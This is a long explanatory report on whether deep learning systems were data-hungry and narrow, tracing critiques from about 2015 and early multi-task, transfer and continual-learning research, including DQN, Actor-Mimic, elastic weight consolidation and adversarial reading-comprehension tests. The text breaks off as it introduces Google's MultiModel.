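# Can data-hungry, narrow AI systems learn many domains? How the answer changed from 2015 to 2026

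## The terms, and four claims inside the view

Deep learning gets a computer program to do a job by adjusting it on examples, without anyone writing out the rules. The program is an artificial neural network, which turns an input (an image, a sentence, the screen of a video game) into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that chain are the network's weights, and a large network has billions of them. Each training step compares the network's output with the right one, computes an error score called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step very many times.

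Around 2015, many researchers held that neural networks could learn only one task at a time, and only from very large data sets, and that more data or larger networks would not change this. Engineers have since built networks that handle many kinds of work, and the dispute is now about what that breadth consists of. Some of its terms, especially "general" and "data-hungry", have more than one meaning, so two people can accept the same facts and still disagree over the words.

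In this report, a task is one job with its own inputs, outputs and measure of success, such as playing one Atari game or translating English into German. A domain is a family of tasks that share subject matter or a kind of data, such as mathematics, speech or robot manipulation. A narrow system is a trained system that performs one task or a few closely related ones.

### General algorithms and general systems

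A general algorithm is a training procedure that researchers can run afresh on many different tasks. Each run produces its own set of weights. A general system performs many tasks with one set of weights. Someone who applies a general algorithm to 57 Atari games ends up with 57 networks, and the one for Pong has never learned anything about Space Invaders. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, described the agents of their day in these terms: "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not". (Their own agent played all 57 games with a single set of weights.)

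So a long list of successes in different fields is evidence for a general algorithm, but little evidence about general systems. Generality is also a matter of degree. An agent that plays 57 Atari games is more general than one that plays a single game, but still narrow compared with a person.

### Four claims

The view of 2015 contains at least four claims, and each can be true or false whatever the others are:

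1. Deep learning needs very large data sets.
2. Each trained system does one thing.
3. What a system learns on one task does not carry over to another.
4. More data and computing power will not change this.

The claim about data still had wide support years later. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) started from the premise that deep networks often need a large amount of labelled data. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) observed that networks often need more direct experience of a task than a person could get in a lifetime. A network that learned a new task from about as many examples as a person needs would be evidence against the claim. But a network that learns a new task from ten examples may first have trained on billions of words, so it needs little data only if those words are not counted.

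A single network with fixed weights would be strong evidence against the claim that each system does one thing if it performed many different tasks about as well as separate networks trained for each task. Performance matters because a network that plays fifty games badly is only weak evidence against the claim. How different the tasks must be is a matter of judgement.

The claim that learning does not carry over is false if training on one task measurably improves performance on another. The last part of this section covers some mistakes that are easy to make when measuring this.

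The claim about scale is a forecast about a trend, so no single system can refute it. A series of networks that differ only in size or amount of training data would count against it if, as size or data increased, the networks needed less task-specific data, handled a wider range of tasks, or carried over more of their learning to other tasks. If the improvement later levelled off, a weaker form of the claim would survive.

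Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. One network might play 57 games without its learning on any game helping it with the others. A laboratory might instead train one network on a broad collection of images and then adapt a separate copy to each medical specialty. Each copy would benefit from the earlier training, but would still be narrow. Either approach might need enormous amounts of data.

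### Training on several tasks at once

Multi-task learning is the direct way to build a general system: train one network on several tasks at the same time. Typically most of the weights are shared and a few belong to each task alone. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, write the usual objective as a weighted sum of the task losses. For T tasks it is

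L(θ) = c₁L₁(θ) + c₂L₂(θ) + … + c_T L_T(θ)

where θ stands for all the network's weights, L₁ is the loss on task 1, and the coefficient c₁ fixes how much task 1 counts. Training looks for the θ that makes the total small. At each step the update to a shared weight is the sum of the updates that the separate tasks call for, each multiplied by its coefficient.

Researchers call it interference when tasks require opposite changes to the same weight. As an invented example, suppose that lowering the loss on task A requires raising a shared weight by 3 units, and lowering the loss on task B requires reducing it by 1. With equal coefficients, the weight goes up by 2, which lowers the total loss and improves task A but makes task B worse. Sener and Koltun concluded that minimizing a weighted sum of the losses makes sense only when one set of weights serves every task well, which they thought was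 rare.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, gave the idea a precise form. A task's gradient is the list of slopes of its loss, one slope for each weight. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, that is, if its cosine is negative. Conflict alone does no harm, on their account, because the average of the gradients still points downhill for the total. The harm comes when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply along the way. Then the step follows the larger gradient, and the slopes at the starting point overstate the gain on its task and understate the damage to the other. Their remedy replaces a conflicting gradient g₁ by

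g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

which removes the part of task 1's update that runs directly against task 2, and does the same for task 2 in turn. (In the one-weight example nothing would be left of either update. In a real network two gradients hardly ever point in exactly opposite directions.) Yu and colleagues reported large gains from this, above all in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward.

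Later studies cast doubt on the remedy. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several such methods with the plain sum of losses on image classification and a reinforcement learning benchmark. Once they gave the plain sum the usual stabilising techniques from single-task training, no special method consistently beat it. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached much the same result on language and vision tasks by choosing the sum's coefficients well, but left open whether this holds for reinforcement learning.

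Perhaps the networks were too small. Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective*, argued that task losses stop competing once the single network is expressive enough, though their evidence came from small composite pictures of clothing. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, tested a wider range of cases and varied the size of the network. As networks grew, joint training tended to improve relative to single-task training, and for one pairing, photographs with sketches, it went from worse to better. Gradients conflicted about equally often at every size, so these conflicts seem to be a normal part of joint training and a poor predictor of whether it harms the finished network.

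Interference still occurs, however. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) examined one model that both interprets and generates images, and reported a correlation of 0.84 between the performance changes predicted from the gradients and those that followed. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, also found interference in language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. When they used reinforcement learning to train for mathematics and general chat together, the mixed model did worse than the specialist in each. Even a mixture with 90% mathematics fell short of training on mathematics alone. Repairing the gradients did help here. Applied separately inside each component of the network, the repair raised average scores across three domains by a little over 4 points.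 Both models are small by the standards of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the gap greater size alone would have closed.

### Training in stages

A network can also train on its tasks one after another. Pre-training is a long first round of training on broad data, such as a large collection of text. Fine-tuning continues training from the resulting weights on a smaller, more specific data set.

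Zero-shot use means giving a trained system a task with no examples of it, and few-shot use means giving it a few. In-context learning means the system uses instructions or examples in its input to do a task, while its weights stay the same. For example, a user of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could type in a few translated sentences and then a new one to translate. The effect lasts only as long as the input does, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights permanently.

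Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on a later one. Like interference, it happens because the tasks share weights, but the network is no longer training on the earlier task, which would correct changes to the weights that harm it. When Cai and colleagues trained a model on chat and then on mathematics, its chat scores dropped sharply, while the opposite order reduced its mathematics scores less. They also found that the first round of training could hold back the second. A model that began with mathematics ended 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained on chat alone.

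### How to measure transfer

Transfer is the effect of training on one task on performance, or on speed of learning, in another. To measure it from task A to task B, researchers train two networks of the same design. One learns A and then B, the other starts B from random weights ("from scratch"), and both get the same amount of data on B. Then

transfer = performance on B after A − performance on B from scratch

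The result is positive if A helped and negative if it did harm.

Wang and colleagues say that both networks must use the same learning algorithm. If one compares the network that learned A with the best known method for B alone, the difference may come from the methods rather than from A. (Their own formula subtracts errors, where lower is better, so their "negative transfer gap" is positive when A did harm.) *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) restates the measure for pre-training and fine-tuning, with A as the pre-training data.

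The other condition is that the networks get the same amount of data on B, and the amount chosen can determine the answer. In an invented example, task A is naming birds in photographs, task B is naming butterflies, and each network's score is the percentage of new butterfly photographs it names correctly.

| Butterfly photographs in training | From scratch | After birds | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
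| 100 | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| 1,000 | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| 10,000 | 82% | 86% | +4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 94% | 94% | 0 |

With 100 butterfly photographs, what the network learned from birds (edges, wings, how to ignore foliage) doubles its score. With a million, it can learn all of that from the butterfly photographs alone. A researcher who ran only the first row would report that a great deal carries over from birds to butterflies, one who ran only the last would report that nothing does, and both would be right for the amount of data they tested. Comparing scores across rows is a mistake. The network scores 60% after birds with 100 photographs and 82% from scratch with 10,000 because it had more butterfly data in the second case, not because learning from birds did harm.

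Real transfer can be negative at the bottom of such a table. Wang and colleagues point out that with no labelled data on B, the baseline is little better than guessing, so almost any prior training helps, whereas with abundant data, even a slightly different source can hurt. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) makes the same point. Wang and colleagues add that the effect of more data is mixed, because labelled examples of B also help a good algorithm tell which parts of A are worth keeping.

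The table allows a second reading. The network that learned birds first reaches 60% with 100 butterfly photographs, and the network from scratch needs 1,000 to get there, so the birds were worth 900 butterflies. Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer in this way, in units of data, for language models that learned English text and then the programming language Python. For a network of 40 million weights with 300,000 characters of Python, pre-training on text was worth roughly a thousand times as much Python as the network had. While Python was scarce, their results fitted a simple formula:

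D = k × F^0.18 × N^0.38

D is the amount of extra Python that would have helped as much as the text did, F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, N is the number of weights (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions) and k is a constant. D grows much more slowly than F, so ten times as much Python cuts the ratio of D to F by a factor of between six and seven. With plenty of Python, the smallest networks, of about a million weights, did better when trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, as if pre-training had made the weights too rigid to adapt, but they had not tuned the training for this case and thought that large networks might behave differently.

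Pre-training reduced the amount of Python data needed, but it used about 24 billion characters of text. Transfer of this kind is strong evidence against the claim that learning does not carry over. It is weaker evidence against the claim that deep learning needs very large data sets, because much of the data is now needed for pre-training instead of for the task.

By the formula's exponent for N, a network ten times as large gets about 2.4 times as much out of the same text. When Hernandez and colleagues enlarged the networks but held the Python data fixed, the networks trained from scratch eventually stopped improving, while those first trained on text kept improving. A sceptic in 2015 who looked only at networks trained from scratch on one modest data set would have been right to expect little from size. The measurements cover one pair of data types and one network design, the transformer,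 and Hernandez and colleagues did not know whether other pairs would follow the same law.

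## 2012 to 2018: the case that deep learning was data-hungry and narrow

Two systems did much to make deep learning's reputation in these years, and the critics drew on both. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) described a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, or about 1,200 per category. On new photographs, its first choice was wrong 37.5% of the time, and the right label was missing from its five best guesses 17.0% of the time, which was considerably better than any earlier program.

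The other system was the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which the AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2015. It learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each action a that the player could take on screen s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to come if the player takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one in order to explore. Training moves each estimate towards

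r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next screen, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less. DQN also stored its past play and kept training on random pieces of it, a technique called experience replay. When DeepMind switched this off, performance fell severely.

DeepMind tried DQN on 49 games and compared it with a professional games tester. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for the human-normalised score:

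100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

DQN reached human level on 29 of the 49 games, if human level means a score above 75 on this scale. DeepMind used the same algorithm and settings for every game but trained a new network for each one, so a general algorithm produced 49 narrow systems.

### Two hours against 924

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) compared the amount of practice behind these scores. The professional had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had trained on 200 million frames of each, or about 924 hours of play, nearly 500 times as much. DQN also reused each frame about eight more times through experience replay.

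Lake and colleagues looked most closely at Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. After the full 924 hours, DQN scored less than 10% of what the professional did. (This is a plain share of the professional's score. Random play earns about 1.5% on the same measure.)

Newer variants of DQN did far better. One that replayed its memories more selectively reached 83%, and another that also used its weights more efficiently reached 96%. So the original low score was a weakness of one algorithm that other deep learning methods could overcome. These variants still needed a great deal of play. After two hours, as long as the professional had practised, the variant that eventually reached 83% was below 3.5%. It reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours.

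Two of the authors also tried the game. After watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, each beat the professional's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes of practice, scoring 7,810 and 6,710. The experiment is weak because it had only two players, both authors, but the gap between 20 minutes and hundreds of hours is too wide for that to matter much. The choice of game is a bigger problem. Frostbite was one of the games on which DQN did especially poorly, so it exaggerates the gap in final scores, though not the gap in data, because DQN trained for as long on every game.

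The standard collection of handwritten digits has 6,000 training images of each digit. The best networks trained on it misread only 0.2% of new images, which is close to human performance, but a person can learn to recognise an unfamiliar character from a single example.

A reviewer of an early draft objected that the person and the network were not really doing the same task, because the person had spent years solving problems that overlap with Frostbite, while DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and thought this was the same point they were making. They argued that people learn quickly because they never start from scratch, so a machine that learns like a person must also have prior knowledge to use.

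The objection still limits what the comparison can show. The comparison is good evidence that the networks of 2015, when they started from random weights, needed far more experience of a task than a person does. Even that need later shrank, and by 2021 better algorithms could learn many Atari games from about two hours of play. But the comparison doesn't show how much a network would need if it already had broad experience, and in 2016 hardly any such networks existed to test. Any count of a network's data that includes this earlier experience should also include the person's childhood experience.

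### Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued more generally that deep learning was the wrong thing to rely on. He also ran a company, Geometric Intelligence, that worked on learning from small amounts of data, so he had a commercial interest in the alternative.

Marcus (2016), in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, a talk for the website Edge, argued that the recent successes came where data was easy to collect. A program can easily play an Atari game over and over, and it has only eighteen actions to choose from (nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button). A household robot has a vast number of possible actions and cannot learn by making millions of mistakes, because even one, such as putting the cat in the dishwasher, would be unacceptable. Marcus called videos of robots using deep learning to open a bottle "narrow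 demonstrations" and thought the robots might fail with a bottle of a slightly different size.

He thought language had a different problem. Transcribed speech is easy to get, but linguists have to write any data set that pairs sentences with their meanings, and the number of possible sentences is endless. Yet children work out their language by the age of three from what he called tiny amounts of data. This part of the argument holds only if the data needs labels, since unlabeled text was already plentiful.

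Marcus (2018) set out ten problems with deep learning, starting with its need for large amounts of data. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately say whether they have any schmisters. Marcus wrote that deep learning, by contrast, had no way to learn an abstraction from a definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

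The next criticism was that deep learning had limited ability to transfer what it learned. Marcus proposed that the field aim for general game playing, where learning one game must help with another. Learning one first-person shooter, for example, should help a system play another with entirely different images and equipment. A system that learned many games separately, like DeepMind's, "would not qualify".

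He thought both problems, and several of the others, arose because networks do well close to their training examples and badly further away. He illustrated this with an experiment he had run in 1997, in which he trained small networks to output whatever binary number they received as input, with one unit for each digit. All the training numbers were even. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, turning 15 (1111) into 14 (1110), for instance. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output unit had been trained only to produce 0. Adding more units or more layers between input and output did not help.

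How much this proves is debatable. Two rules fit the training data equally well: copy every digit, or copy all but the last and write 0 there. People choose plain copying because they have seen a lot of copying, which is again prior knowledge that the network lacked. Marcus did report that training the network on odd numbers in a different context made no difference. But experiments on such small networks could not settle what a large network with varied training would do. For evidence about modern systems, he relied mainly on two experiments by other people.

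### Breakout with the paddle moved

Lake and colleagues had predicted that changing the colours of the objects in a game would ruin DQN's play unless it was retrained, but they did not test this. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious ran a similar test on A3C, a more efficient successor to DQN. They trained it on standard Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a bank of bricks, and then had it play altered versions with no further training. One version raised the paddle by a few pixels, and another put a wall in the middle of the screen, so the player had to aim around it. A third had a single group of bricks that reappeared in a new place whenever the ball hit it. The last had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in the air.

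The table shows average scores per game. Kansky and colleagues tested A3C with the screen image alone and with extra input that marked the objects. Their proposed alternative, Schema Networks, learns explicit rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan.

| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
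| Paddle raised | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A widely shared video of DeepMind's earlier system included the claim that the system had realised that digging a tunnel through the bricks was the best tactic. Marcus replied that it had no idea of a tunnel or a wall, and had only learned what to do in particular situations. The scores in the table fit his view, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Kansky and colleagues gave no score for A3C on standard Breakout, so the size of the drop is unknown. They trained A3C on 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had for each game, so it may have played poorly even on the standard version. The scores also varied a lot from game to game, with a spread of 20 points either side of the 0.6 average for the raised paddle.

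Another of their tests avoids some of these problems. They trained both methods until neither was improving, on a version in which only a brick's colour decided the reward. Six colours earned a point, two lost one, and the bad bricks were in random positions. Then they put all the good bricks on one side of the screen and all the bad ones on the other. Schema Networks aimed for the good side, while A3C showed no preference. It had apparently not learned that colour decided the reward.

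These tests did not measure transfer in the strict sense, because Kansky and colleagues did not train an A3C network from scratch on the altered versions for comparison. A network can fail at first on an altered game and still relearn it quickly. They came closer with Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C designed for transfer. After 100,000 frames of standard Breakout, a Progressive Network still needed considerable training on the version with the wall, but they did not compare it with one trained from scratch.

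### A distracting sentence

The other experiment concerned language. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested sixteen published systems on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase in the paragraph. The systems did well on the usual test, where the best had an F1 score of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the right one.

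Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. A program drafted it by changing the names, numbers or adjectives in the question, choosing a false answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. A leading system correctly answered John Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean after Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback of that name who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

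The mean score over the sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%, the figures that Marcus quoted. One of the sixteen was a simple statistical baseline with no deep network, but every system lost about half its score or more. The 36% also comes from the harsher form of the test, which tried up to five sentences on each system and kept the one that did the most damage. People fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under the same rule, partly because five chances to make a mistake lead to more mistakes than one. A fairer comparison uses one sentence chosen at random. On that test, people scored 89.2 and the systems averaged about 47, which is still a very large gap.

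Jia and Liang then retrained one system on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on the distractor test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, barely above the 34.3 it would have scored without retraining. It seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the particular false answers it had seen.

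This experiment showed that a system could do well on a task's usual test and still fail on new examples that people found easy. It covered only one task, so it could not show whether learning carries over from one task to another. It therefore supports Marcus's claim about distance from the training data more directly than it supports his claim about transfer.

### What ImageNet training did for other vision tasks

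By then there was good evidence that what a network learned on one task could carry over to another, at least between vision tasks. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) divided ImageNet's categories into two halves, A and B. They trained one network on A and copied its early layers (the first stages of its computation) into a second network, whose other layers started from random weights. Then they trained the second network on B.

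With the copied layers held fixed, the first two worked about as well on B as layers trained on B itself, while later ones worked less well. When the copied layers continued training, the new network became more accurate than one trained on B from scratch, by 1.6 percentage points on average. The gain is small, but one might have expected none, because B had hundreds of thousands of labelled images of its own. The fixed later layers worked even less well when the two halves were less similar, with man-made objects in one and natural objects in the other, but they still did better than random layers.

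In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) applied a network trained on ImageNet to tasks further from its original one, including recognising indoor scenes, bird species and kinds of flower. They left the network's weights unchanged and used the numbers from one of its late layers to describe each new image. For each task, they trained only a simple classifier on those descriptions. These classifiers usually beat systems that specialists had built for the task.

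These results are enough to reject the claim that what a network learns on one task never carries over to another. Marcus had written only of a "limited capacity for transfer", which is compatible with both studies. Every task in the two studies began with a photograph, so neither tested transfer between separate domains. Photographs of birds, flowers and kitchens all contain edges, textures and shapes, so a layer that detects edges is useful for all of them. There was no reason to expect that layer to help with translating a sentence or planning a route through a game, and a network built to take in photographs could not accept a sentence as input. The decline in transfer between natural and man-made objects suggested that transfer might shrink further as tasks grew less alike, but neither study measured it beyond images.

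The systems were still narrow because each new task needed its own classifier or a retrained copy of the network. They also all depended on ImageNet's large set of labelled photographs.

### Description and forecast

The critics' case was strong as a description of the leading systems of the time. The ImageNet network and DQN needed very large amounts of data, and each trained network did one thing. But DQN was narrow partly because DeepMind chose to train a separate network for each of the 49 games. Its results therefore could not show whether one network could learn them all, which other researchers had already begun to try. The claim that learning would not carry over between domains was plausible, but these experiments hardly tested it.

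The forecast that more data and larger networks would not help had the least evidence. Apart from Marcus's 1997 work, which added units and layers to small networks, none of the experiments above included the series of networks needed to test it. Jia and Liang's retrained reading system came closest to a modern test. It showed that more data of one kind could teach a system to handle only that kind, which is a reason to doubt that more data would help, but they did not try adding many kinds at once.

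Some prominent researchers expected progress to slow. Marcus quoted François Chollet, a Google researcher, who wrote in December 2017 that vision and speech had reached diminishing returns. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the ImageNet paper. Hinton had come to doubt the standard training method because it depended on labelled data, and he thought the field would probably need entirely new methods. These were informed opinions rather than measurements. They also had to be weighed against deep learning's recent revival, which Marcus himself attributed partly to more data and computing power.

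The critics' forecasts were more careful than the blunt version of the view. Lake and colleagues expected future neural networks to look very different, and thought they might acquire the missing prior knowledge by learning related tasks. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with systems that manipulate explicit symbols, and he attached the words "thus far" to most of his ten complaints. He allowed that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. He thought it was useful to train networks without labels, for example by having them predict the next frame of a video, but expected the resulting systems to need just as much data as before.

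## 2015 to 2018: the first networks trained on many tasks at once

In *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) tried the simplest way to teach one network several Atari games, by training a single DQN on eight of them. The network often did reasonably well on a few, such as Boxing and Enduro, but made little or no progress on others, such as Breakout and Pong. Giving each game its own final layers and sharing only the early ones hardly helped.

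### Copying eight experts

Actor-Mimic has two stages. First, a separate DQN, called an expert, learns each game in the usual way. Then a single new network, the student, learns to choose the actions the experts would choose.

An expert's outputs are its estimates Q(s, a) of the total reward to come, and their range can differ widely from game to game. Parisotto and colleagues found it difficult to train a student to copy these numbers directly, so they turned them into probabilities:

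π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

The sum runs over all the actions a′ in the game. The action with the highest estimate gets the highest probability, and the probabilities add up to 1 in every game, however large its rewards. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much of the probability goes to the best action. The student's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the expert's. During training the student plays the games itself, and the expert supplies the target probabilities for each screen the student reaches. Training on the student's play worked better than training on the expert's.

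The student had the same design as a single expert. After 25 million frames of each game, its best score was 108% of the expert's best on Atlantis, 98% on Breakout, 93% on both Boxing and Pong, 85% on Enduro, 64% on Space Invaders, 63% on Crazy Climber and 24% on Seaquest. Parisotto and colleagues described this as close to expert level on seven of the eight games, which is generous for Space Invaders and Crazy Climber. They had picked games that suited DQN, except for Seaquest, where the expert itself was poor.

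Still, a network big enough for one game could hold most of what eight experts had learned. The trouble with direct training therefore came mainly from the training method, not the network's size. But Actor-Mimic saved no data on these games, because all eight experts had to be trained first.

Training on many games could reduce the data needed to learn later ones. To test this, Parisotto and colleagues trained a larger student network on 13 games, removed its output layer, and used the remaining weights as the starting point for a DQN on a new game. They compared this DQN with one of the same design that started from random weights. The table gives average scores on the seven new games.

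| New game | 5 million frames, random start | 5 million frames, pre-trained | 10 million frames, random start | 10 million frames, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 203 | 309 | 259 | 311 |
| Star Gunner | 1,508 | 4,000 | 45,322 | 53,642 |
| Video Pinball | 10,383 | 57,114 | 11,893 | 123,337 |
| Krull | 6,754 | 7,277 | 6,005 | 7,835 |
| Road Runner | 26,639 | 23,391 | 31,647 | 31,416 |
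| Gopher | 1,820 | 1,029 | 1,539 | 1,142 |
| Robotank | 21.1 | 16.9 | 34.0 | 23.0 |

Pre-training clearly sped up learning on Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball. The difference on Breakout was greatest early in training. After 2 million frames, the pre-trained network scored 102 and the one without pre-training scored 5. Pre-training helped a little at the start on Krull and Road Runner, but gave no significant benefit on Gopher and slowed learning on Robotank.

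The pattern makes sense. One of the 13 training games was Pong, in which the player also hits a ball with a paddle, so what the network had learned about finding the ball was probably useful in Breakout and Video Pinball. Robotank was the only game with a first-person view in three dimensions. These explanations came after the results, though, and the scores are noisy. The pre-trained network's average score on Video Pinball rose from 34,908 after 9 million frames to 123,337 after 10 million.

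A variant of the method also trained the student to predict the numbers in the experts' last hidden layer. On Star Gunner, this student passed 18,000 points after 3 million frames, while the network that started from random weights needed 8 to 9 million. But on Breakout, the student finished with a lower score than the randomly initialized network. So in 2015 there was some evidence that learning one game could help with another, as Marcus would ask for in 2018, but how much it helped depended on the game and on details of the training.

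### Adding a little translation to parsing

Language researchers were trying similar combinations. *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Luong, Le and colleagues, 2015) used networks in which an encoder summarises the input as a list of numbers and a decoder writes the output one word or symbol at a time. Tasks with English input can share an encoder, and tasks with English output can share a decoder.

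One such task was parsing, which means marking the grammatical structure of a sentence. A network trained only on parsing, with 11 million parsed sentences, had an F1 score of 92.2, a measure that gives credit for each phrase marked correctly. When Luong and colleagues added one batch of English-to-German translation for every twenty batches of parsing, the score rose by only 0.2 points, to 92.4. With equal amounts of both, it fell to 91.5. They also reported a record of 93.0, but they got it by combining six networks, while the previous record of 92.8 combined five.

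The gain was much larger when parsed sentences were scarce. With only 40,000 of them, a network trained only on parsing scored 43.3, and one also trained on ten times as many batches of translation scored 55.2. The baseline was weak because the networks lacked attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder look back at each word of the input. Earlier work had found attention crucial for parsing with so little data. Part of the gain may also have come from extra training on parsing rather than transfer from translation. By the published settings, the joint network seems to have gone through the 40,000 sentences about 135 times, compared with 40 times for the network that only parsed.

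Training on parsing also helped translation. One batch of parsing for every hundred batches of translation raised the translation score from 14.3 to 15.8 BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches one by a person. But at that rate the network was trained too little on parsing, and its parsing score fell to 39.8. In another experiment, Luong and colleagues combined German-to-English translation with writing captions for photographs. A small share of captioning improved translation, but equal shares made the network worse at both. Whether transfer was positive or negative could thus depend on the proportions of the tasks as well as on which tasks were combined.

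### Learning tasks one after another

In all these experiments, the data for every task had to be available at the same time. A person can learn to drive years after learning to read, without having to keep practising reading in between. Researchers use the term continual learning for learning new things one after another, over a long time, without losing the old ones. Networks did badly at it because of catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to store old data and keep mixing it into the training, but the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks.

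Progressive networks, a DeepMind design from 2016, avoid forgetting by adding weights. When training on a task ends, the researchers freeze all the weights and add a new set, called a column, for the next task. The new column also receives the outputs of the older columns' layers, so it can use what they have learned. Later training cannot change the older columns, so the network forgets nothing. But it gets bigger with every task, and an early task cannot benefit from anything the network learns later. Reuse was not automatic either. When Kansky and colleagues put a wall in the middle of Breakout, a progressive network still needed considerable training.

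Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, kept the network at a fixed size. They started from the fact that many different settings of the weights perform a task equally well. After the network has learned task A, there is therefore probably a setting nearby that also performs task B. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, looks for it by adding a penalty to the loss while the network trains on B:

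L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, and the sum runs over every weight i. θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is the value it had when training on A ended. F_i estimates how sharply the loss on A would curve upwards if weight i moved, and so how much that weight matters to A. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

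The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. Suppose λ is 1, and training on B would move two weights by 1 unit each. If F is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, the penalty is 5 for moving the first and 0.05 for moving the second. Training will then mostly change the second weight. The F values come from the Fisher information, which takes little computation even for a large network.

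Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested their method on images of handwritten digits. They made new tasks by shuffling the pixels of every image in a different fixed random order for each task. Ordinary training on a second task ruined the network's performance on the first. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task much better but left the network unable to learn the second properly. When the penalty was stronger for weights that mattered more to the first task, the network learned both.

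The harder test used ten Atari games per run, drawn from 19 that a DQN trained on that game alone could play at human level. The network trained on one game for a long stretch, then on another, and sometimes returned to an earlier one. Each game could add at most 1 point to the total, for human level or better, so the maximum was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the network could never play more than one game at a time. With elastic weight consolidation it learned several, but its total was still lower than that of ten separate DQNs.

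The network had other help. It had about four times as many weights as a standard DQN, with a few reserved for each game, and it kept a separate memory of recent play for each game. Another program identified the game on the screen. Telling the network which game it was playing, instead of relying on that program, improved the total score only modestly. The penalty took effect only after 20 million frames of a game.

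Kirkpatrick and colleagues identified a likely reason for the remaining gap. When they disturbed only the weights that had no importance according to the F values in a network trained on one game, its score still dropped. The method underestimated how much some weights mattered, so learning new games probably still damaged some old skills. The ten-game experiment showed that forgetting in networks of fixed size could be greatly reduced, though only across games of the same general kind.

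### Speech, pictures and text in one network

Atari games all have the same kind of input, a screen, and the same joystick. In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues at Google (2017) trained a network called the MultiModel on a much wider mixture of eight tasks at once: recognising speech, classifying ImageNet photographs, writing captions, parsing English, and translating English to and from German and French.

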